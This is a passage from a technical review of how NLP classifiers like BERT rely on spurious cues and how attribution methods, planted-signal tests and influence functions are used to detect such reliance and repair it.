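Ravuru and Srivastava included a control in which UNMASK should confirm nothing. They ran it on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where it picked out candidate cues such as "terrible", "stupid", "excellent" and "superb". These words are strongly associated with the label (odds ratios average about 5) because they express the opinion the task is meant to measure. Only five of the ten cues on SST-2 and eight of the ten on IMDB occurred often enough to test. UNMASK confirmed none of them, and the average shifts were under one point. The researchers take this as a sign that the test works, and at one point describe the words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore.

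BERT is very unlikely to ignore the word "terrible" in a film review. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost "terrible" had to remain just as unfavourable, through either a replacement or the rest of the text. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of these stay the same, so the prediction would hardly change even if the model depended entirely on words of praise and blame. The control shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words when others convey the same sentiment. Another result in the paper supports this reading. When the researchers erased the corresponding features from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92 to 72 per cent, though they regard this as a much cruder intervention.

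On CivilComments, the same procedure gave the opposite result. The largest shift there, −66.8 points on BERT, was for derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". UNMASK lists these words as a spurious cue, but an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. The test evidently doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, so Eisenstein's point applies here too, that someone who knows the task has to decide first which features are relevant. After that, the edits are informative about cues like sentence length, which can at least be changed without changing the meaning.

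### Repairing the classifiers

If the reliance UNMASK found is real, training a model to ignore the confirmed cues should improve its predictions where those cues mislead. This training is convenient to set up because the lines of code can sort the training set by cue and label without human annotation.

The most effective correction on MNLI was a form of product-of-experts training. The main model trains in combination with a small model that receives only the cues, so learning what the cues already predict does little to improve the combined prediction. The method also gives more weight to examples where cue and label disagree. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5 to 78.6 per cent.

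BERT's starting score is barely above the 50 per cent it would get by always answering "entailment", so a gain of 12.6 points is substantial. But the improved model still got only 19 per cent of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 35 per cent of the constituent pairs right. On lexical overlap it averaged 55 per cent, but scores varied widely between copies trained from different random starting values.

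For CivilComments the researchers used a simpler method, retraining only the network's final layer on data where each cue appears equally often with both labels. BERT's worst-group accuracy, again over 16 groups defined by label and identity, rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, slightly above the 70.1 that an earlier study achieved with groups labelled by hand. Six of UNMASK's ten cues contained identity terms, which the system found without access to the identity labels. The ten words most associated with toxicity were all insults, and balancing the data on them gave 64.8 per cent. With product-of-experts training, however, the insults did better, giving 69.3 per cent against 66.0 for UNMASK's cues.

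RoBERTa scored 55.7 per cent on its worst group here before any repair and 72.1 per cent afterwards. Its score before the repair was lower than BERT's, although it did 22 points better than BERT on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that better pretraining helps a model see past word overlap but does not help it separate mentions of identity from toxicity. Two models are too few to establish that, but they do show that a model's resistance to one cue does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

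Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, and found cues such as length and formatting. They did not test any models on these cues, so the results describe only the data.

All of this is limited to cues that can be written in a line of code, which excludes topic and tone. Cues that GPT-4o never proposes also go untested.

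### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Large language models learn from instructions on many subjects, and some datasets phrase all the instructions for one task in much the same way. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models learn to treat a question's syntactic template, a frequent sequence of parts of speech, as a sign of its subject. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same template.

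To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in or what genre a film belongs to. The facts fell into four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. The researchers gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, with deliberately vague wording. Facts about countries, for example, said that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such examples.

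They then tested the models on the trained sentences and on four variants. Three variants kept the pattern but changed the words: one replaced important words with synonyms, one replaced them with antonyms, and one filled the pattern with random words. The fourth was a paraphrase with a different structure. They also put the facts from one domain into another domain's pattern. The instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 gave the following shares of correct answers.

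| Model size (parameters) | Own pattern, trained wording | Own pattern, synonyms | Own pattern, random words | Another domain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 91% | 24% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 91% | 22% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

Switching to another domain's pattern reduced accuracy by between 41 and 54 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Using antonyms within the original domain made almost no difference. Accuracy there stayed at 90 per cent or above, so the models' answers depended little on what was stated about the two things.

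The drop is large, but the correct answer may not have stayed fixed. Because the wording was vague, the sentence form was the main indication of which fact the prompt asked for. A person who had studied the same 21,606 examples might also take a sentence in the genre pattern to be asking for a genre, and be puzzled to find a city in it. The experiment shows that the models learn a link between form and subject when the data contain one and offer little else to go on. The claim about grammar also needs qualifying, because accuracy fell below 25 per cent when random words filled the same pattern. The sequence of parts of speech therefore can't be enough on its own, and the models seem to need roughly the right words as well.

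Shaib and colleagues next tested for the same effect in models they had not trained, using instruction templates from three tasks in FlanV2, a public training collection. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, natural language inference, and summarising news articles, and the main results are for the first two. On the tweets, with synonyms in the instruction, accuracy fell from 85 per cent within the domain to 48 per cent outside it for OLMo-2-7B, from 69 to 36 for GPT-4o, and from 100 to 44 for GPT-4o-mini. On the inference task, accuracy fell by 15, 23 and 31 points respectively. The researchers describe Llama-4-Maverick as relatively unchanged. This is true of the inference task and of the tweets with synonyms, where accuracy stayed at 33 per cent, but on the tweets with antonyms it fell from 67 to 22.

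These drops are hard to interpret because of how the researchers defined a domain. They didn't know which templates went with which inputs in training, so they counted a combination as "in-domain" if the model had answered it correctly in the original wording and as "cross-domain" if it had not. They then compared the two sets on reworded versions. A model will usually do better on rewordings of questions it got right than of those it got wrong, so we should expect some drop even if grammar had no effect. The numbers of prompts may also have been tiny, since Llama-4-Maverick's scores on the tweets are all multiples of one sixth in-domain and one ninth cross-domain.

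Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also tested no reasoning models. OLMo-2's training data are public, so someone could settle the matter by counting which templates appeared with which tasks in training, defining the domains by those counts instead of by the model's answers, and running the comparison again.

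## Highlighted words, tested on models with a planted signal

Someone has to suspect that a cue matters before they can test it by editing it out of a text. Feature attribution might reveal cues that nobody suspected. An attribution method scores each word in an input for its contribution to one prediction, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights. A developer who sees "ambiance" highlighted in review after review, for example, might begin to suspect that the model relies on it. This works only if the highlights are faithful, and methods that are all supposed to be faithful often highlight different words in the same text.

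### From a prediction to word scores

A neural network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, and let f(x) be the model's score for a label before the model converts it into a probability. The gradient ∇ᵢf contains one rate for each number in xᵢ, which is how fast f changes as that number changes.

The simplest method scores a token by the size of its gradient:

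gradient norm: sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖ = √(sum of the squared entries of ∇ᵢf(x))

This is the L2 norm. Some researchers use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, and others take the plain average of the entries. A norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for the label or against it. Gradient times input can. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

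gradient times input: sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Both methods use only the gradient at the actual input. A trained model's output may be nearly flat there even if the word was decisive. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, an input that supposedly contains no information, and averaging the gradient at m points on the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

integrated gradients: sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

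With enough steps, all the token scores add up to f(x) − f(b). The baseline b can be all zeros or the repeated embedding of a placeholder token, such as the one that replaces hidden words in BERT's pretraining.

LIME needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random words hidden, records the model's output p for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words that remain:

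LIME: choose the weights w that minimise Σ π(z) (p(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)², summed over the copies z

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if it hides the word, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and wᵢ is the score of word i.

A toy model with two numbers per embedding is small enough to work through by hand. To score a review, it doubles the first number in each word's embedding, adds the second, and sums the results over the words. "Lovely ambiance, cold soup" scores 2.

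| Word | Embedding | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Integrated gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | (1, −1) | 2.24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ambiance | (1, 1) | 2.24 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| cold | (−1, 0) | 2.24 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| soup | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The gradient is (2, 1) for all four words, so its norm is always √5, or about 2.24, and doesn't distinguish "ambiance" from "soup". Gradient times input gives exactly what each word adds to the total, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. The other baseline compares each word with a stand-in worth one point, so every score drops by 1 and "lovely" scores 0. LIME, fitted to this model's raw score, would match the zero-baseline column if it deletes hidden words, and the other baseline's column if it replaces them with the stand-in.

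One column compares each word with nothing in its place and the other compares it with a particular token, so neither is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method of this kind depends on such choices and that researchers should report them along with the highlights.

The toy model also weakens a common argument for gradients. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), the main reason to trust them is that a linear model's gradient consists of its weights, which clearly explain its output. That is true if each word has its own weight, but in the toy model all four words share two weights. In a deeper network the gradient does vary between words, because each word's effect depends on the others, but it then describes the model only for inputs very close to the one being explained.

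Transformers such as BERT also compute attention weights, which look like ready-made attribution scores. At each layer, the model updates a token by averaging over all the tokens using these weights, which add up to one. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. The dispute is over whether a large weight on a word means that the model's prediction depended on it. According to Madsen and colleagues, studies have reached contradictory conclusions using different measures of what makes a good explanation. One measure is agreement with other attribution methods, but if attention and gradients disagree, either could be wrong.

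### Why the answer has to be known in advance

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly methods for scoring words can disagree. It applies four of them to BERT's prediction for one sentence from the SST-2 film reviews. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model has learned to associate certain names with good reviews could find evidence for or against this in the same sentence, depending on the method.

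Some of this conflict may come from direction, since a word that pushes strongly against the predicted label can have both a large gradient norm and the lowest signed score. But direction can't fully explain such conflicts, because they are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

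Human judges can't settle which highlights are faithful, as Serrano warned, and a convincing explanation may mislead them. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) cites studies in which misleading explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender. Researchers have also judged attribution methods by how much the predicted probability changes when they remove the highlighted words, or by agreement with the model's internal representations. Bastings and colleagues note that these measures led to different recommendations, so they don't settle which highlights are faithful either.

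Experimenters plant a signal to test methods that highlight important words. If they know that a model relies on a certain token, they can check whether a method ranks that token first.

### Three planted signals

Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that don't occur in any of their texts and used them in three kinds of signal.

| Signal | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | The token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
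| Token in context | The same, but only if a third invented token is also present |
| Ordered pair | Both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label |

The two-token signals imitate a cue that earlier researchers had found in the IMDB film reviews. Some of these reviews contain the writer's rating, such as "3 out of 10", and BERT learned to largely ignore the rest of any review that had one. A "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review, so a method has to pick out the combination of tokens to reveal the cue.

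The researchers used SST-2 (about 20 tokens per text), IMDB (texts about ten times as long), and a collection of Wikipedia comments (9 per cent of them toxic). They made each dataset 20 per cent larger by adding synthetic examples. For each one, they took a random text, replaced its label with one chosen at random, and inserted the tokens for the new label at random positions. They also inserted single tokens from the two-token signals into some of the ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

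They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, on each of the nine enlarged datasets. Before judging any highlights, they ran two checks on test sets in which every example contained the signal. The trained models had to score close to 100 per cent, and none scored below 99.7. Models trained on the original data had to do no better than chance, and they scored 50 per cent. The high scores must therefore have come from the planted tokens, not the rest of the text. On ordinary test examples, the planted signal lowered the models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

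They graded the highlights in two ways. Precision@k is the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the signal, where k is 1 for the single-token signal and 2 for the others. Mean rank is the average number of tokens one must read down the ranking to find the whole signal. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other 26th, its precision on that text is 50 per cent, but its rank is 26, which is further than most developers would read.

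### Which methods found the signal

The table below gives precision in per cent, averaged over the three datasets. It also lists the method's settings, because they affect the results. A random ranking scores between 3 and 6 per cent.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
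| Gradient, average of entries | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients, stand-in token as baseline | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 77 | 77 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was clearly the best method, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Its lowest precision on any dataset was 87 per cent, for the token in context in IMDB's long reviews. For the LSTM it was among the worst, and on the toxic comments it ranked the single token first only 37 per cent of the time. Gradient times input scored perfectly on the LSTM's single tokens but poorly on everything BERT learned. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have direct connections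 that skip over parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

Success with a single-token signal did not reliably predict success with the other types of signal. Gradient times input always found the LSTM's single token, but its precision on the token-in-context signal fell to 76 per cent on SST-2 and 35 per cent on IMDB.

Some methods look worse by mean rank than by precision. For BERT and the ordered pair in IMDB, the gradient norm found both tokens within the top 2 on average. LIME needed the top 56 tokens, integrated gradients with a stand-in token needed 83, and gradient times input needed 189. A random ranking needed 162 in the LSTM experiments. Since gradient times input had a precision of 50 per cent on this dataset, it must often have ranked one token of the pair near the top and the other near the bottom.

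Details that papers often leave out had large effects. Averaging the gradient's entries lets positive and negative ones cancel, and for BERT this cut precision to less than half of what either norm achieved. For integrated gradients on BERT, the choice of baseline had a large effect, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 mostly made little difference. LIME on BERT improved from 44 to 70 per cent on IMDB's ordered pairs when the number of copies rose from 100 to 1,000, but tripling it again added only one point. LIME also tended to do better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than with the mask token from BERT's pretraining, possibly because fine-tuning includes unknown words but never uses the mask token.

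Starting from the probability instead of the raw score made little or no difference to the gradient methods, because the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. This factor is the same for every token in the text, so the ranking of tokens stays the same. For integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path from the baseline, so the ranking can change. With a stand-in baseline on the toxic comments, switching from raw scores to probabilities reduced the method's single-token precision on BERT from 70 to 28 per cent.

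Such details may explain some earlier poor results. Another group, which combined highlights with influential training examples, looked for a single planted token in SST-2 and found it ranked first only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to averaging the gradient entries. That is probably only part of the explanation, because their own averaged gradients ranked the token first about 41 per cent of the time.

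The results come from one training run per model, so differences of a few points mean little, though a gap like 99 to 43 is unlikely to be luck. The planted signals were also unusually easy to find, because they determined the label completely and used tokens with no other meaning, whereas a word like "ambiance" only makes a label more likely. The researchers recommend the gradient norm for anyone who uses BERT and wants to know whether a simple combination of tokens decides the label, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also works for the much larger models that came later.

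The researchers also graded only texts containing a signal that the model was using, so a method that always highlights odd-looking tokens, whether or not the model relies on them, would have done very well.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did test for false alarms, though with images. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

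To confirm that a network f relied on signal c, they took images that lacked the signal and that f didn't assign to the associated class j. They then added the signal and counted how often the prediction switched to j:

spurious score = P( f(x with c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and those with a score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as normal. This test is a counterfactual edit, which works here because the experimenters know which signal to add.

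The researchers compared each highlighted image with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a standard measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to zero. On dog photographs with a tag, plain gradients scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks, which ignored it. On hand X-rays, the networks that relied on the tag scored higher, but the difference was small (0.65 against 0.56). A developer could therefore conclude very little from seeing the tag highlighted. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even for networks that depended on it.

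They also compared the faulty and normal networks on images without any signal, which are the only images a developer has if nobody knows about the tag. The highlights differed somewhat between the two. But a developer normally has no second network for comparison, and highlights on an image without a tag can't point to the tag.

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Depending on the condition, participants saw the predictions alone or with one kind of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights pixels by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much a user-defined concept affects the output, and influence ranking shows the training images that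 mattered most. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who didn't know what to look for never clearly rejected the faulty model. The explanations lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, which Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant, but a 3 expresses doubt at most. Among participants warned about possible signals, only the TCAV group rated the faulty model below 3. With SmoothGrad, the warned and unwarned groups both gave the normal model a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3, so the warning didn't visibly make the highlights more useful.

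The argument about missing signals also applies to text, since highlights on a review that never mentions the ambiance can't reveal that the model relies on the word. But a highlighted word is easier to interpret than a patch of pixels, because it has a meaning and a reader can ask whether it ought to matter. "Ambiance" is therefore more like the hospital tag, while the length of a hypothesis or its overlap with the premise is more like the blur, because no particular word is responsible. Bastings and colleagues chose cues made of tokens for this reason, and doubt that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. The similarity scores and ratings are for images, so a study of people reading highlighted text could turn out differently.

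### Highlights that follow the input more than the model

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) challenges one of the best-known successes of attribution. In 2019, researchers used a method called LRP to explain a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than in the other. LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not learned to use it, though the usual conclusion is that LRP revealed what the classifier had learned.

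Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the mark was informative. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on informative watermarks relied on them, so their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures in which the mark was equally common for both animals. The other networks showed no such fall.

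The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with the mark and about 1 without it under all three conditions. The mark's presence accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the mark had been informative or balanced in training accounted for 2 or 3 per cent. The highest values came from networks that had never encountered a watermark in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar pictures.

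Part of this may be less damning than it looks. When the networks trained without watermarks were tested on pictures where half had the mark, their AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.87. The unfamiliar mark evidently disturbed their predictions, so the highlights were right to include it. A network trained on balanced watermarks may also have to use the mark to remove its effect on the image of the animal. The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have distinguished the first group of networks from the others by showing a consistent push towards "dog".

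Even so, these highlights would mislead someone who wants to know whether a network has learned a bad cue. Another experiment makes it hard to attribute the problem to the networks. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed as well as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the mark was present, and so did integrated gradients for networks whose training images included watermarks.

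Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply by numbers taken from a word's embedding, so a word whose embedding has large entries might get a high score, much as a bright pixel might in an image. One could test this by planting a token that is equally common under every label and checking how often the methods highlight it. Bastings and colleagues' training data included tokens that didn't predict the label, but they graded highlights only on examples where the planted signal decided the label.

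Highlights can also look better without much change in what a model relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, trained networks to recognise items of clothing on photographic backgrounds. As a cue, they planted a coloured square, a matching background or a tint over the whole picture. Training methods that penalised highlights outside the clothing raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same random-cue pictures.

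### Combining highlights from several collections

Each set of highlights explains only one prediction, and a developer can't read thousands of them. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) combines the scores across whole collections of texts to find words that a classifier may be misusing.

Their first step is to run a trained BERT classifier on a collection and record how much attention the final layer pays to each token when it forms the representation that determines the label. They average these weights over every occurrence of a word, with an adjustment for the model's confidence, and rescale the result to an importance I. Rare words can get a high average by chance, so the final score includes a penalty that shrinks as the number of occurrences c grows:

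score = log(I) − λ / log(1 + c)

The top of this list mixes relevant words with incidental ones. To separate them, the second step applies the same classifier to a different collection, rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts one set from the other. "Great" drops out because it is important in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" stays in because it matters only for films. Unfortunately, "delicious" also stays in because it matters only for restaurants, even though it is clearly relevant.

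The third step is meant to remove words like that. It replaces each candidate with synonyms and keeps the word only if this noticeably changes the classifier's accuracy. In one example, the classifier's prediction for a complaint about a container that let bread go stale changed from negative to positive when "loaf" replaced "bread".

To evaluate the lists, the researchers showed three crowd workers each word in several sentences and asked whether it determined the sentiment. If not, the word counted as a true shortcut. These are the shares of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

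| Collection | Step 1: attention | Step 2: comparison | Step 3: synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The shortcuts that remained after these steps include "ambiance", "patio", "bartenders" and, for kitchen equipment, brand names such as "Cuisinart". Replacing attention with integrated gradients in the first step gave similar results, with 34 per cent for SST-2 and 60 per cent for Yelp. The choice of attribution method may matter less because of the later steps, or both methods may share the same faults.

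The crowd workers behind these percentages could judge that "Cuisinart" doesn't express an opinion, but not whether the classifier relies on it. The method infers that reliance from the attention scores and the synonym test, and the replacement words are often not synonyms. One of the paper's examples replaces "iPhone" with "ipod", and another reads "keep loaf I made fresh", which isn't grammatical. When a prediction changes after such a replacement, the odd wording may be the cause.

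The comparison step also assumes that relevant words matter in both collections and shortcuts in only one. A cue common to both, such as a numerical rating that reviewers leave in the text, would be mistaken for a relevant one. The method mainly handles single words, so it would be unlikely to find shortcuts based on word order or overlap.

One of the tests comes closer to having a known answer, because earlier researchers had designed its dataset to make a classifier rely on gendered words. They had collected short biographies of surgeons and other physicians, then removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians. Wang and colleagues found six of the twelve gendered words among their top ten candidates and nine among their top 50. Masking the shortcut words during training reduced the gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, almost entirely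 because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.5 to 92.4 per cent.

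## Tracing a prediction to training examples

Highlights can show a developer that "ambiance" raised a review's score, but not how the model came to rely on that word. To find out, the developer needs to identify the training reviews responsible, which may be one prolific reviewer's work, a mislabeled batch, or thousands of ordinary reviews. Reading training examples could also expose cues that no single highlighted word can show, such as the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis.

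A direct way to find the training examples that most affected a prediction is to delete each example in turn, retrain the model and compare the predictions. With 10,000 examples, this takes 10,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids the retraining by adapting a method that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points with the most effect on a regression. The adapted method gives each training example an influence score, which estimates how a prediction would change if that example were removed or given more weight.

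### Deriving the score

Let θ stand for all the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over the n training examples. If one example z now gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights are those that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Call the resulting change in the weights Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

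∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, and after a small step Δ it is about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast the slope in each direction changes as each weight moves. Leaving out products of two small quantities gives HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This change in the weights alters the loss on a test example t by about ∇L(t, θ̂) · Δ. Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so

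change in test loss on removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Without the factor 1/n, the right-hand side is the influence score. If it is positive, the model would do worse on t without z.

The simplest model has one weight and predicts the same star rating for every restaurant. With half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is the average rating, and H is 1. If 100 training ratings average 3 stars, the gradient for a 5-star rating is 3 − 5 = −2, so the formula estimates that deleting that rating will change the average by −2/100, or −0.02. The true change is −0.0202. For a test review with 4 stars, the formula estimates that the loss will rise by 0.02, and the actual rise is 0.0204.

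In larger models, the inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring those examples' resistance to the removal of z. An unusual example has more influence because few others constrain the weights in the direction of its gradient. Examples that the model fits badly also tend to have more influence, because their gradients are larger.

Koh and Liang tested the method on a bias they had created. They trained logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. Its coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of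 the 127 features had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child. But the researchers also computed influence scores for one misclassified child, and the scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that ∇R(θ̂) is zero. It also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse, and if it curves downwards, the formula finds a peak in that direction instead of a low point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights meets both conditions, but neural networks usually meet neither, because engineers stop training early and the loss has many dips and ridges.

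The standard repair is damping, which replaces H with H + λI. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so a large enough λ makes the curvature positive everywhere. It is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their trained values. The calculation then works, but the result describes a model retrained with that penalty rather than without it.

Koh and Liang checked damped scores on a small image network that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 weights. The researchers also measured the actual changes by continuing to train from the existing weights instead of starting over, which would have added random variation.

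### Influential examples for BERT

BERT has over 100 million weights, so its Hessian, H, is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang's method approximates the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient step by step, without storing H, and then multiplies the result by each training example's gradient. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested whether the resulting scores are reliable in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*.

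To reduce computation, the researchers fine-tuned only BERT's last four layers and its output layer, on 10,000 examples per task. The sentiment model, trained on SST-2 film reviews, was 89.6 per cent accurate. The inference model, trained on MNLI with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label, was 84.6 per cent accurate. The researchers explained 50 sentiment predictions and 30 predictions on HANS, the test set in which every hypothesis repeats words from its premise. Scoring all the training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card. They chose the damping value to keep the calculation time reasonable, so it may not have been the most accurate value.

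Their scores measure support for the label the model predicted, whether or not it was correct. To check the scores, the researchers removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained the model, and recorded how much its confidence in the original prediction changed. The results below are averages over five random starts.

| Examples removed | Sentiment (points) | NLI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive 10% | −6.00 | −11.62 |
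| Most opposing 10% | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Scores nearest zero, 10% | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random 10% | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Removing the most supportive examples clearly lowered the model's confidence the most. Han and colleagues conclude that influence scores are reliable for BERT on both tasks, but random removal is a weak comparison. For one of the HANS predictions, all four supporting training pairs listed in the paper have the predicted label, and both opposing pairs have the other label. If this is typical, removing the top tenth mostly removes examples with the predicted label, which would lower the model's confidence in that label whatever the examples contained. Removing random examples with the predicted label would have been a fairer test. The experiment also tests groups of 1,000, so it can't show that the few examples a developer would read at the top of the list are the most influential.

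Han and colleagues also compared influence scores with highlights. They deleted one word from a test input, recomputed the scores, and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same.

| Word deleted | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest highlight score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middle score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Lowest (most negative) score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

On sentiment, deleting the word that most supported the prediction changed the list of influential training examples most, as expected if the two methods agree, but on NLI the largest change came from deleting the word that most opposed the prediction. Training examples containing the most supportive word also had higher influence than others on sentiment, but not on NLI. The researchers conclude that the methods disagree on NLI, and suggest that influential examples suit that task better because its answers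 depend on how several words interact.

On both tasks, deleting a word with an extreme score changed the list far more than deleting one with a middling score. The methods therefore roughly agree on which words matter, and their disagreement on NLI is about which way those words push the prediction. Errors in the highlights may explain this disagreement. Han and colleagues computed the highlights with gradient times input. Bastings and colleagues later found that, for BERT, this method ranked a planted token first less than half the time.

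### Looking for a cue among the examples

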